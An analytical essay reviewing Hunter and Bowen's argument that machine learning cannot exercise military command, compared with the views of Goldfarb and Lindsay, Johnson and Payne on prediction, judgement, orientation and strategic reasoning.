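# Hunter and Bowen's "AI major-general" paper in the debate on AI and military command

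## What Hunter and Bowen argued in 2023

In August 2023, Hunter and Bowen, two scholars at the University of Leicester, argued in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that artificial intelligence, in the form it then had, would never be fit to command in war. They held that command requires a kind of reasoning that machine learning does not perform, and that more data or computing power will not change this. They called it "dangerously wrong" to predict that AI will come to assist with command decisions or make them.

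The argument matters because armed forces are buying AI for their headquarters as well as their weapons. In May 2025 the US Army's leaders told the force to build AI into command-and-control nodes to speed up decisions, as William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College recount in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*. By April 2026 the US Secretary of War was calling for AI adoption at "wartime speed", according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in the use of lethal force. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) describes the new headquarters systems as spreading the work of thinking across people and machines, which is a bigger change than doing the old staff work faster. If Hunter and Bowen are right, an army that buys such software in the hope that later versions will be able to do the commander's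 job is mistaken about what it is buying.

The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published the paper online on 7 August 2023 and then in volume 47, number 1 (2024), pages 116 to 146. Cameron Hunter was a research associate in nuclear politics at Leicester. Bleddyn Bowen was an associate professor of international relations there and had written two books on space and war. Their title plays on the Major-General's song in Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Pirates of Penzance*, whose singer has memorised facts of every sort but knows almost nothing about the warfare of his own century.

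### The terms

Command is the authority to direct military forces and the decisions a commander makes in using it. Command and control, or C2, also includes the staff, procedures and systems that carry out command. US Army doctrine makes a similar distinction, which Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe in *AI Command and Staff* as the "art of command" and the "science of control". Hunter and Bowen's thesis is about the art of command. It allows for software that handles control tasks, such as calculating how much fuel a brigade needs for a road march.

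Machine learning means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Hunter and Bowen call machine learning as it stood in 2023 "narrow AI", meaning AI built for limited tasks. They write in an endnote that its opposite, "general" AI, "only exists in science fiction".

Induction is inferring what is likely from past observations, while abduction is inferring an explanation, possibly an unfamiliar one, for incomplete or surprising evidence. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who named abduction, illustrated the difference with an example that The Cynefin Co, a consultancy, repeats. If someone draws handful after handful of white beans from a bag, they may conclude by induction that all the beans in it are white. If they instead find a few white beans on a table and know that a nearby bag holds only white ones, they may conclude by abduction that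 the beans came from that bag. This second conclusion may be false, since the beans could have come from anywhere, but it offers a cause that one can check.

Hunter and Bowen define inductive and abductive logic in terms of deciding rather than inferring, a difference that matters later. In their wording, which Barry and Wilcox reproduce, inductive logic is "deciding based on predictions drawn from prior observation", and abductive logic is "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable".

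### From Clausewitz to the limits of machine learning

Hunter and Bowen's argument starts from the view of war held by Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* appeared in 1832. In this view, war is uncertain because reports are late, false or missing. It is interactive because the enemy also thinks and will adapt to what you do. It is political because its purpose comes from outside the fighting and can shift while the fighting goes on. Shaheer Ahmad (2026) restates the point in *How the Nature of Warfare Affects the AI Optimism*, using Clausewitz's word *Zweikampf* (duel) to describe war as a contest between two political wills, and concludes that war is not a "bounded enterprise".

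Hunter and Bowen's argument depends heavily on the word "bounded". *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review of systems that learn by trial and error, describes the fog of war in engineering terms as "partial observability", meaning that some information is missing, some is planted by the enemy, and some arrives late. This description assumes that the situation has a definite state and that there is a known list of states it could be in, so a program can assign a probability to each. Hunter and Bowen argue that a commander has no such list.

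Hunter and Bowen's second step is therefore to argue that command needs abduction, along with other kinds of inference. In their view, command decisions also take "the good judgement to know when to use each one", which they say AI technologies cannot exercise.

The third step is that machine learning works by induction. A system fits itself to past cases and extends the pattern to the next one. It is therefore subject to the problem of induction, which goes back to David Hume. Past observations don't guarantee that the next one will resemble them. The paper lists the problem among its keywords. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal soldiers' joke on the subject, in which American officials feed all their data on the Vietnam War into a computer, ask it when they will win, and go home for the weekend. On Monday they find a card in the tray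 that reads, "You won in 1965."

Hunter and Bowen conclude that if the two logics are not interchangeable, more data and computing power will only make an inductive machine better at induction. They apply this to tactics as firmly as to strategy, which sets them apart from milder sceptics. In one endnote they praise two naval writers, Adam Aycock and William Glenney, for saying that the Go-playing program AlphaGo "ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy". They then complain that Aycock and Glenney are "not pessimistic enough", because they seem to credit AI with some tactical sense and never examine the logic it uses to make decisions.

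Much of this comes from *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 book by the computer scientist and entrepreneur Erik Larson. Hunter and Bowen cite it in nine of their 128 endnotes and thank a colleague for introducing them to it, which gave them "the initial spark" for the paper. Larson holds that intelligence needs abduction, that AI research has produced systems only for deduction and induction, and that nobody has a research programme that would lead to abduction. The last claim is good reason to doubt a salesman's forecast, but it describes the current state of the science and doesn't show that AI will never perform abduction. Even a sympathetic reviewer, in Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, names abduction as the one subject he wished Larson had said more about in an interview on the book.

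Hunter and Bowen build on Larson by adding the military part of the argument. They cite the Duke of Wellington's remark that the whole business of war is finding out what you don't know from what you do, which he called "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". Wilcox and Metcalf quote the same remark and label it "the art of deduction". Abduction is the better label, and Hunter and Bowen cite the remark directly after an encyclopedia article on abduction.

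An invented example illustrates Hunter and Bowen's argument. A commander faces an enemy camped behind a ridge. Over the past months, the camp's noise and cooking smoke have died away at dusk on forty evenings, and on thirty-four of them the enemy had gone by morning. When the same thing happens tonight, induction gives an 85 per cent chance of a withdrawal. Then a patrol reports that somebody has spread straw along a lane leading towards the commander's own lines. Straw deadens the sound of wheels, and a withdrawing army has little reason to quieten a road that leads forward. The commander guesses that the enemy is bringing up guns and wants the camp to look empty. He could not have got this idea from the forty earlier evenings, because the records of them don't mention straw. The guess may be wrong, since a cart may simply have lost its load, so he sends another patrol.

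### Games, and a tank battle

Optimists about military AI often point out that machines beat the best humans at chess and then at Go, and they see war as a harder game. Hunter and Bowen respond by ranking games by difficulty. At the top they place undecidability, which they call "the biggest hurdle we identify".

Checkers is the easiest of these games to solve. Researchers did so in 2007, and a computer can now play it without ever losing. Chess and Go have too many positions for anyone to do the same, but the number is finite, so a perfect strategy exists even if no computer will ever find it. Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game about duelling wizards, is undecidable. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) showed how to arrange the cards so that the game carries out the steps of any computer program, and the first player wins if and only if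 that program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. No general procedure can therefore determine the winner of every game of Magic, however much time or memory a computer has. The paper's proof uses tournament-legal decks and doesn't depend on luck or hidden cards.

Hunter and Bowen argue that if the outcome of a card game with printed rules can be impossible to calculate, the outcome of war, which has no such rules, must be too. But the theorem applies equally to human and computer players. In the 2019 construction, the rules force every move on both sides. A follow-up, *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), describes such positions as "zero-player" Magic and likens them to a simulation that simply runs. A human grandmaster is no better placed than a computer to predict the outcome, unless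 human minds can do what no algorithm can. That is a large and much-disputed claim, and the card game provides no evidence for it.

A player can win a game without solving it. Chess and Go remain unsolved, yet machines beat people at both. Hunter and Bowen cite a 2023 report of a human beating a strong Go program. This is fair evidence that such programs have blind spots, but it is also awkward for their argument because another computer program had found the winning tactic.

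So undecidability supports less than Hunter and Bowen claim. It counts against the view that enough computing power would let a headquarters calculate the outcome of a war, but it cannot show that a general will guess better than a machine.

The other half of their case against games concerns simulation. Their example is 73 Easting, a tank battle in the Iraqi desert in February 1991 in which American armoured cavalry destroyed a Republican Guard force within hours. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, rebuilt the battle as a computer simulation and drew "lessons" from it. Hunter and Bowen cite DARPA's 1992 report close to a 2023 paper by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues on generative models that deteriorate when they train on their own output. They probably pair the two to suggest that simulated battles cannot make up for the shortage of real ones. Every variation in a rerun of 73 Easting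 comes from rules that somebody wrote after learning how the battle went. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* raises the same worry when it asks whether wargames built on machine learning would put their users at a disadvantage, since the models rely mainly on historical data and are in that sense conservative.

The phrase "kitsch visions of war" in the subtitle should probably be read this way too. Kitsch is art that gives an easy and flattering version of its subject. A vision of war as a board with two players, clear moves and a winner has the same fault, because it keeps the battle but leaves out the politics and the confusion. Hunter and Bowen blame the optimists' choice of games, not gaming as such, and note that many manual wargames "make pains to simulate friction". They also cite Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, on the official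 version of this vision. Suchman's *Imaginaries of omniscience* quotes members of a US national commission on AI, who announced in 2021 that "AI will transform all aspects of military affairs". Suchman treats this claim as a statement of faith.

### Does the divide hold?

If we set undecidability aside, Hunter and Bowen's argument depends mainly on the claim that machine learning is induction and so cannot do abduction. There are several reasons to doubt the logic of this claim.

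One argument is that the way a system came about need not limit what it can do. Natural selection keeps whatever bred successfully, and no step in that process involves explaining anything, yet it produced brains that explain. In the same way, fitting a large model to data might produce machinery that proposes causes and compares them. Experiments are needed to find out whether any model contains such machinery, because calling the training "inductive" doesn't settle the question. *LLMs for theory-building* adds that inductive reasoning can imitate abduction by brute force, generating so many candidate answers that one of them fits.

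The straw on the lane raises a related difficulty. It was new to the commander's records, but armies have muffled their wheels for centuries. A system fitted only to those forty evenings could not explain the straw, while one fitted to all of written military history might well make the connection. Hunter and Bowen therefore need explanations that are new to everybody, which are much rarer than explanations new to one headquarters, and which human commanders often miss as well.

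Some writers go further and argue that machine learning has always been abduction. Sapir (2022), in *Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data*, starts from a dictionary definition in which induction takes a property already known to hold for some members of a class and extends it to all of them. A learning program starts with observations rather than a known property, and must find the pattern that unites them. Peirce used "abduction" to mean guessing a hypothesis that accounts for the facts. Sapir then formalizes the idea mathematically. A hypothesis h is a function, and a learner scores it by how badly it explains the data. In the simplest case, the learner takes the distance between h(x) and the observed value y at each data point, combines those distances into a single number, such as their average, and prefers the h with the lowest score. Sapir shows that all fourteen standard textbook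 methods tested in the paper fit the general scheme. KMWorld's *The Dethroning of Deduction* makes the same point in passing, that machine learning "also uses abduction".

I would not count this as a refutation, if "explanation" means what it means to a general.

The learner Sapir describes picks the best-fitting function from a family its designer chose beforehand, and any function that fits well enough counts as an explanation. The commander's guess about the guns did not come from any such family. But Sapir's argument still undermines the claim that machine learning is simply induction, and Hunter and Bowen's syllogism depends on that claim.

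Philosophers disagree about what counts as abduction. Magnani, in *Frontiers of Abduction*, calls its status "very controversial" and lists among the open questions how it differs from induction, and whether it covers only the invention of hypotheses or their evaluation too. Davey, in *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, doubts that the usual formula, inference to the best explanation, captures how people arrive at explanations. Hunter and Bowen's definition, "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable", avoids these disputes, but it describes a commander's situation rather than a procedure. It therefore gives no test for whether a machine has followed one, and even a coin toss would fit it.

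*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that debates about military AI often leave it unclear which systems they are about. The criticism is partly fair here, because Hunter and Bowen's premise is about machine learning, while their conclusion is about AI's usefulness in command. Many AI systems combine machine learning with other methods. AlphaGo also searched through possible moves, and Hunter and Bowen themselves note that IBM's quiz-playing Watson had human-written rules to guide its inductions. An argument about what induction alone can do largely does not apply to such systems.

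Hunter and Bowen's best reply would be to rely less on logic and more on how war differs from games and programming. A program that plays Go against itself learns from correct results because the rules determine who won, but no rules determine who would have won a war. Wilcox and Metcalf make this point against self-play, arguing that simulations still depend on the available data and that a machine with a bad starting point will learn the wrong lessons. Brute-force guessing works in programming because guesses can be checked, but there are few chances to check them in war, where testing a guess may mean losing a patrol or a brigade. An enemy who learns what pattern a system expects also has good reason to supply that pattern and then do something else.

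This is a much stronger position, but it isn't quite the one in the abstract. If the trouble is poor feedback, better feedback would help, and the claim changes from "never" to "not while war gives so few trustworthy lessons". Poor feedback is also a problem for human generals, who get few wars to learn from. Hunter and Bowen cite a well-known essay on that problem, "The Use and Abuse of Military History", in which the historian Michael Howard compared the officer to a surgeon who practises all his life on dummies for one real operation. To show that humans keep an advantage over machines, they would have to say what an officer brings to war that his training did not teach him. One plausible answer is a lifetime of guessing at other people's motives, though that is an advantage in experience rather than in forms of inference.

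## Other sceptics: Goldfarb and Lindsay on prediction and judgement, Johnson on the decision cycle

Before Hunter and Bowen wrote, others had defended the weaker claim that AI will disappoint commanders as long as it has so little to learn from in war. Avi Goldfarb teaches at the University of Toronto's business school and works on the economics of AI. Jon Lindsay, now at Georgia Tech, studies how armed forces use information technology. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argued in *Prediction and Judgment*, published in *International Security*, that AI will make people more important in war. Their argument draws on economics and doesn't depend on a theory about which forms of inference a machine can perform.

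### Cheap prediction

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data come from the world. Prediction fills in what the data leave out, so it includes recognising a tank in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Judgement determines which outcomes matter and how much, and action carries out the choice. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, their summary for a wider readership in The National Interest, they write that a program can estimate the chance of rain from past weather, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies the bother of carrying an umbrella.

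Suppose p is the chance of rain, w is how much you mind getting wet, and c is how much you mind carrying an umbrella. Taking an umbrella makes sense when p × w is greater than c. Machine learning supplies p, and you supply w and c.

The economic part of the argument concerns complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so organisations make more predictions, and each one needs data and somebody to judge what to do about it. Firms such as Amazon and FedEx did well out of AI because they had invested in their data and knew what they wanted to predict. An army at war often has neither advantage, because the enemy hides and falsifies the data, and allies, ministries and generals disagree about the aim.

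Much depends on whether people can settle the judgement in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier essay for the Brookings Institution, compare this to medicine. Some diagnoses lead to one agreed treatment, which a developer can write into the software. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies from patient to patient, so a doctor has to decide each time. The essay then sorts military tasks by the two conditions for using AI.

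| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The top right-hand case, a clear aim but poor data, is the most dangerous because the clear aim makes the task look ready for automation. A weapon programmed to destroy enemy vehicles but trained on only a few poor images may fire on civilians or its own side. In intelligence work, by contrast, there may be far more drone footage than anyone can watch, but what is worth looking for changes with the mission, and a person has to notice when it has changed.

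Goldfarb and Lindsay draw two strategic implications in the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022). One is that adopting AI will make armed forces more complex, since they will need people to look after the data and make the extra judgements. According to the Brookings essay, much of this work is likely to fall on junior ranks. It borrows General Charles Krulak's "strategic corporal", whose small decisions can have large political effects, and adds that this corporal will now also have to be "a talented hacker".

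The other implication is that data and judgement become targets. An enemy can poison the data a system learns from, spread disinformation, or present targets so controversial that a coalition quarrels over whether to strike them. If a system becomes good at solving one problem, the enemy has reason to present it with a different one. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to be slow and confused, unlike the many writers who expect them to be fast and decisive.

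Goldfarb and Lindsay's early evidence from Ukraine fits their argument, but it is thin, because it comes from one war that was still in its first year when they wrote. They note that Western agencies used data analytics to follow the fighting, and that AI was lengthening the war by helping Ukraine to hold out. They blame Russia's intelligence failures more on the insularity of its leaders than on poor data.

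### Conditions or logic

Hunter and Bowen treat the article as support for their argument. They cite it in eight of their notes, and their only comment on it praises its discussion of the AlphaDogfight trials.

In 2020 DARPA ran a contest in which an algorithm beat a human pilot in a series of simulated dogfights, as described in *The Rise of the Machines*, from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI. Enthusiasts took the result as a sign of what was coming. According to *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Goldfarb and Lindsay "usefully doubt" it as evidence, because the program had adapted so closely to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it. *The Future of Air Warfare*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, adds that the simulation needs more uncertainty before it resembles real combat. It also points out that missiles already pull more g than a human pilot can bear.

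The two pairs of writers can agree about that failure and still draw different lessons from it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's view implies that the program lacked suitable data, so its makers could train it against simple opponents as well. Hunter and Bowen's view implies that there will always be another gap, because an inductive machine can only extrapolate from its training data. Goldfarb and Lindsay's view is more convincing for dogfights. The physics is known and simulated flights are easy to run, so a developer can find and fill a great many gaps, which nobody can do for the politics of a coalition war.

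Goldfarb and Lindsay's practical advice differs most from Hunter and Bowen's over intelligence and planning. Both pairs accept software for logistics and keep strategy for people. But Goldfarb and Lindsay want AI to support planners and commanders, provided that people guide and audit it. Hunter and Bowen count anyone who predicts that AI will assist with command decisions as a "military AI optimist", which makes Goldfarb and Lindsay partly optimists. Hunter and Bowen complain that two naval writers never examined the logic by which AI decides, and the same complaint would apply to *Prediction and Judgment*.

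The two papers differ in how they divide up thinking, as well as in their advice. Hunter and Bowen treat the commander's guess about the straw on the lane as abduction. Under Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme it would be prediction, the part of a decision that machines are making easier, because the commander is filling in missing information. They would expect a machine to miss the guns only if it lacked the right data. They leave people to decide afterwards how many lives it is worth losing to stop the guns.

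The word "judgement" is also ambiguous, because Hunter and Bowen use it to mean knowing which kind of reasoning suits the moment, while Goldfarb and Lindsay use it to mean placing values on outcomes. A machine that became excellent at abduction would refute Hunter and Bowen's argument but not Goldfarb and Lindsay's, because somebody would still have to tell it what the war was meant to achieve.

An obvious objection to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that a program with records of you leaving the house on two hundred cloudy mornings could estimate w and c from what you did. Judgement would then become one more thing to predict. I think this objection succeeds for choices that people make often. It is much weaker for a government deciding whether a province is worth a war, since that government has few similar choices on record and its members disagree about the answer. Even a perfect estimate of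 what leaders want would not give a machine the right to decide for them. So Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that "only humans can provide the answers" to questions about aims and resolve is stronger as a claim about authority than as one about what software can do.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, tested war against eight conditions that favour machine learning, taken from a 2017 article by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. War rarely offers large sets of comparable cases or clear feedback on whether a decision was right, and it changes while a system is learning. Lindsay notes the irony that people expect AI to speed up war, when a faster war would undermine the stability AI needs. Only the condition that users can tolerate errors seems easier to meet in war, and even that fails for nuclear operations or a hostage rescue.

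Another of the eight conditions is now out of date. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought machine learning suited tasks that don't require long chains of reasoning based on background knowledge and common sense. Lindsay replied that most command decisions require such reasoning. That was a fair point about the systems of 2017, but large language models now reason at length and draw on a vast range of written knowledge. The conditions about feedback and a changing enemy have held up better because they describe features of war that would remain even if the machines improved.

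Lindsay also revived a warning from 1985, when the computer scientist David Parnas explained why he had resigned from a panel advising on software for Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. He argued that the software would have to work the first time, against weapons and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle, and that no one could test it under realistic conditions. Programmers make ordinary military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but they would have no time to do so in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

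Lindsay concludes that automation succeeds where a task is already "institutionalised", meaning that rules, standard forms and routine have made it regular. This theory explains why armies find AI useful in supply and personnel work, and why one success there is little evidence about command. Evidence could also count against it, which is an advantage over Hunter and Bowen's definition of abduction. Its weakness is that nobody has a good way to measure in advance how institutionalised a task is. If analysts decide that only after seeing whether the software worked, no result could count against the theory.

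### Johnson and Boyd's loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described decision-making in conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Many soldiers conclude that whoever completes the cycle faster wins, which makes AI very attractive. James Johnson (2022), then a lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that these soldiers have misread Boyd. He prefers the fuller version of the loop that Boyd presented in 1995, in which orientation shapes the other three steps.

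Orientation is the picture of the world that people bring to what they see. Boyd thought it came from genetic heritage, culture, past experience and unfolding events. When a column of lorries leaves a town, one officer may therefore see a retreat, while another, who has served there before, sees the weekly market packing up. What happens next shapes the picture each officer brings to the following day.

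Goldfarb and Lindsay use the same loop but take nearly the opposite view of orientation. They match data to observing, prediction to orienting, and judgement to deciding, so they expect machines to take over orientation, while Johnson thinks it is the step that most needs a human. They disagree partly because they define orientation differently. Goldfarb and Lindsay mean finding patterns and filling gaps, while Johnson includes culture and emotion. But the difference matters to anyone buying software. Johnson criticises the Pentagon's plan for joint command and control on these grounds, since it would use AI to "make sense" of the strategic environment and includes little about how that would affect strategy.

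Johnson gives several reasons why orientation is hard to automate. A system trained on fixed data has no access to the politics around it, so a person must notice when a change of aims has made the data irrelevant. The cases that matter most also have the fewest precedents. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so a system built to advise in a nuclear crisis would have to learn from simulations. People, "unlike machines", also use abductive reasoning to adapt to situations they have not met before.

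This last reason is very close to Hunter and Bowen's thesis, and Johnson published it in July 2022, more than three months before their journal received their manuscript. He also contrasts what commanders need with "inductive machine logic". Hunter and Bowen cite his article, but only in a note about the AlphaDogfight trials, and they cite the page after his remark about abduction. The overlap is still limited, because Johnson gives abduction only a sentence, while Hunter and Bowen base a whole argument on the contrast between abduction and induction. Johnson also uses the terms loosely, at one point explaining induction as "inference from general rules", which is closer to deduction.

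They also fault favourable uses of Boyd, listing Johnson's earlier book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, as one example. His 2022 article is harder to fault in this way, because in it he too attacks the cult of speed. Johnson reports that other scholars have called the loop unoriginal, too simple and even pseudoscientific. He answers that Boyd meant it as an analogy, not a tested model.

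On that defence, the analogy can help an officer think about command, but it cannot show that a machine is unable to orient itself. Boyd's list describes where people get their picture of the world. Language models also get something from culture and past experience, through the text they learn from, and experiments are needed to find out whether that is enough for them to orient themselves.

Johnson's more original argument is that machines could come to shape strategy without anyone choosing to let them. Many armed forces hope to confine AI to tactical work and leave strategy to people. Johnson doubts that this boundary will hold, because tactical actions have strategic effects and because the software determines what the commander sees. He borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that whoever selects and filters information has power over another person's "cognitive intake".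 A tired, hurried commander will also tend to defer to the machine. Johnson asks how much more human agency there is in a decision based on data a machine has found, sorted and interpreted than in one made by the machine alone.

Hunter and Bowen's argument does not rule this out. Even if they are right that AI is unfit to command, an army could gradually and unintentionally let it do so by relying on it to filter reports.

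Johnson expects problems for both junior leaders and generals. Junior leaders would have to judge in real time whether a prediction is reliable and whether to override it, which he thinks is too much to ask of them even with better training. Generals who could watch every skirmish live would be tempted to run the fighting from a distance, becoming what he calls "tactical generals". Junior leaders would then get little practice in deciding for themselves, which they would need if an enemy cut communications. Johnson's example of what an army could lose is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 overrode an automated warning of a missile attack. The system had mistaken light reflecting off clouds for a missile. Johnson's 2022 article is theoretical and presents its claims as hypotheses for later evidence to test. He went on to write a book on command and machines, *The AI Commander*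 (2024).

### Bargaining and forecasting

In *The More Dismal Science*, a response paper for a conference of economists, Lindsay (2024) asks how AI would affect the politics of war even if it made armies better at fighting. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two states dispute something such as territory. Because fighting is costly, there should always be a division of the territory that both prefer to war. They fight because they disagree about who would win or what the war would cost.

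For example, suppose state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole territory, and each side would suffer losses in a war worth 10 per cent of the territory. A can expect 50 per cent from fighting, so it will accept any deal that gives it more than that. B can expect 30 per cent, so it will concede up to 70. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent therefore keeps the peace.

If AI raises A's chance of winning to 85 per cent, A will want at least 75 per cent. If B knows about the change, it will concede up to 95, and peace is still possible on terms that suit A better. But many military uses of AI depend on surprise, so A may keep its new strength secret. B would then still believe the old figure and concede no more than 70, and the two would go to war. AI might also halve the cost of fighting for both sides, which, with the original chances of winning, would shrink the range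 of acceptable deals to between 55 and 65 per cent.

Lindsay adds that a state that sends robots risks little, so its enemy cannot tell whether it is determined or merely unwilling to lose soldiers. He cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. He thinks AI's overall effect on national security is indeterminate, since it can change power, cost and uncertainty in different directions. He also thinks AI cannot choose what is "worth killing and dying for". He asserts this more than he argues for it, and as before, the claim is more secure if it is about AI's authority to make the choice than about its ability to do so.

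AI prediction has improved much as Goldfarb and Lindsay expected. No AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, until September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

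This counts against the view that machine learning can only repeat the past, because many forecasting questions concern events with no close precedent. Headquarters staff may also be worse forecasters than the professionals were. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". A commander estimating the chance that a ceasefire will last until spring would be foolish to ignore a good forecasting system.

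Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting, but denies that it can be relied on for judgement or that it will end strategic surprise. The contest result is compatible with both denials. Entrants did not have to decide which outcome was worth fighting for, and no enemy was planting evidence to mislead them. The organisers also wrote the questions, so the contest did not test whether a machine would have come up with the question about the guns behind the ridge.

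## Kenneth Payne and the case that machines can reason about strategy, 2016 to 2026

Hunter and Bowen argue most often with Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London. Sixteen of the 128 notes in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* cite his work, two more than cite Clausewitz. Payne has spent a decade studying whether a machine can reason about an enemy who is also reasoning about it, a question that forecasting contests leave open. For most of that time he could only speculate, but since 2025 he has published experiments that offer some of the most direct evidence against Hunter and Bowen's account of what machine learning can do.

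### From tactics to strategy

Payne set out his early view with Kareem Ayoub, an AI researcher who was then a medical and doctoral student at Oxford. Their article, "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", appeared in 2016 in the journal that later published Hunter and Bowen. They argued that narrow AI would very soon upset the balance of power between states, and treated general AI as a more distant prospect.

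In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, a short essay accompanying the article, Payne (2015) explained what this would mean for commanders. Under mission command, which the British armed forces favour, a commander says what he wants and lets the officer on the spot decide how to get it. Satellite links had made it easier for generals to interfere in those decisions. Payne expected AI to push control back towards the front, but into the hands of a machine acting too fast for anybody to supervise. He thought such machines would outfly the best pilots and devise new tactics.

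The same essay raises a problem that Hunter and Bowen could have used. Somebody has to tell the machine what to fight for and how hard, and people often discover how much they want something only as events unfold. Suppose a commander orders a force of robots to take a bridge by noon. At ten o'clock refugees begin to crowd onto it, and he realises that he doesn't want the bridge that badly. He hadn't thought to include such an exception in the order, and the robots attack before he can change it. Keeping a person in the loop would help, but the robots would lose the speed that made them worth having. Payne still opposed a ban, because he thought enemies were unlikely to respect one.

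Payne's 2018 book, *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, puts more weight on how people and machines differ. The historian Ryan Shaffer (2019) summarises its argument in a review with the same title. Payne argues that strategy is a psychological activity, shaped by evolution and rooted in emotion and the need to belong to a group. He finds the same psychology among Greek foot soldiers and in the nuclear age, so new weapons had not changed it. AI might change it, because AI makes decisions as well as processing information, and would make them without human motives. He expected AI to favour the attacker and to speed up the first steps to war. He suggested combining machine and biological intelligence as one way to keep human motives in the decision. Shaffer calls the book "highly speculative", and Payne admits as much in it.

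*I, Warbot* followed in 2021. Carnegie Council (2021) opened a podcast interview with Payne about the book by asking whether AI would make existing military doctrine obsolete. Payne's later summary of the book, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), is more guarded. He writes that machines lack the body and the emotions that shape human judgement in war, "for better and for worse".

Payne is only partly an optimist about AI. He expects a great deal from it, and he worries about it for that reason. He fears a capable machine that doesn't share our motives, while Hunter and Bowen fear that people will trust an incapable one. They agree that the purpose of a war can change during the fighting and that nobody can fully specify it beforehand. They disagree most sharply over tactics, where Payne expects machines to win and Hunter and Bowen think machine logic is unsuited to command at any level.

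Keith Dear makes the bolder optimistic case in "Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making", a 2019 article in the *RUSI Journal*. Hunter and Bowen cite it in five notes, some of them alongside Payne in their discussion of games.

### The objections in the notes

Hunter and Bowen complain that Payne contradicts himself. He describes some aspects of war as "less bounded" and later, they say, argues that war is unbounded. The two statements may be compatible, since a dogfight can be bounded even if the war around it is not. Payne and Ayoub already treated boundedness as a matter of degree in 2016, when they conceded that the best human players could still beat machines at a "less bounded" form of poker.

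The complaint is stronger against Payne's division between tactics and strategy. If the war is unbounded, whether a dogfight is worth having depends on matters outside it, and a machine could win the fight but damage the cause. That is a reason for people to decide when the machine flies, but it doesn't show that the machine would fly badly.

In a second note, Hunter and Bowen say that Payne mentions Gödel's and Turing's "proofs of mathematical incompleteness" without explaining how AI will overcome the problem or engaging with undecidability. This criticism is muddled. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing proved undecidability, so Payne had at least mentioned the result that Hunter and Bowen say matters most. He also didn't need to explain how AI would overcome a limit that applies to human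 generals too.

Hunter and Bowen's argument is stronger on games. In his 2015 essay, Payne recalled that Clausewitz had likened war to a game of cards, and pointed out that a program had recently "solved" poker. The program, Cepheus, had worked out a nearly perfect strategy for one two-player form of the game by playing against itself. It used that strategy against every opponent and didn't need to find statistical patterns in their behaviour, as Payne thought it had. Poker was therefore much weaker evidence about outwitting an enemy than he believed.

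### The prisoner's dilemma

Payne's later experiments also use games, but in these a player does better by working out what the other player intends. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0.

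In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In a longer match the other player can punish it, so the better choice depends partly on how long the match is likely to last. If the chance that the match ends after any given round is p, its average length is 1/p rounds. Against an opponent who cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again, steady cooperation earns you 3/p on average. Steady defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for an average total of 4 + 1/p. Cooperation is better when 3/p is greater than 4 + 1/p, which means p is below one half.

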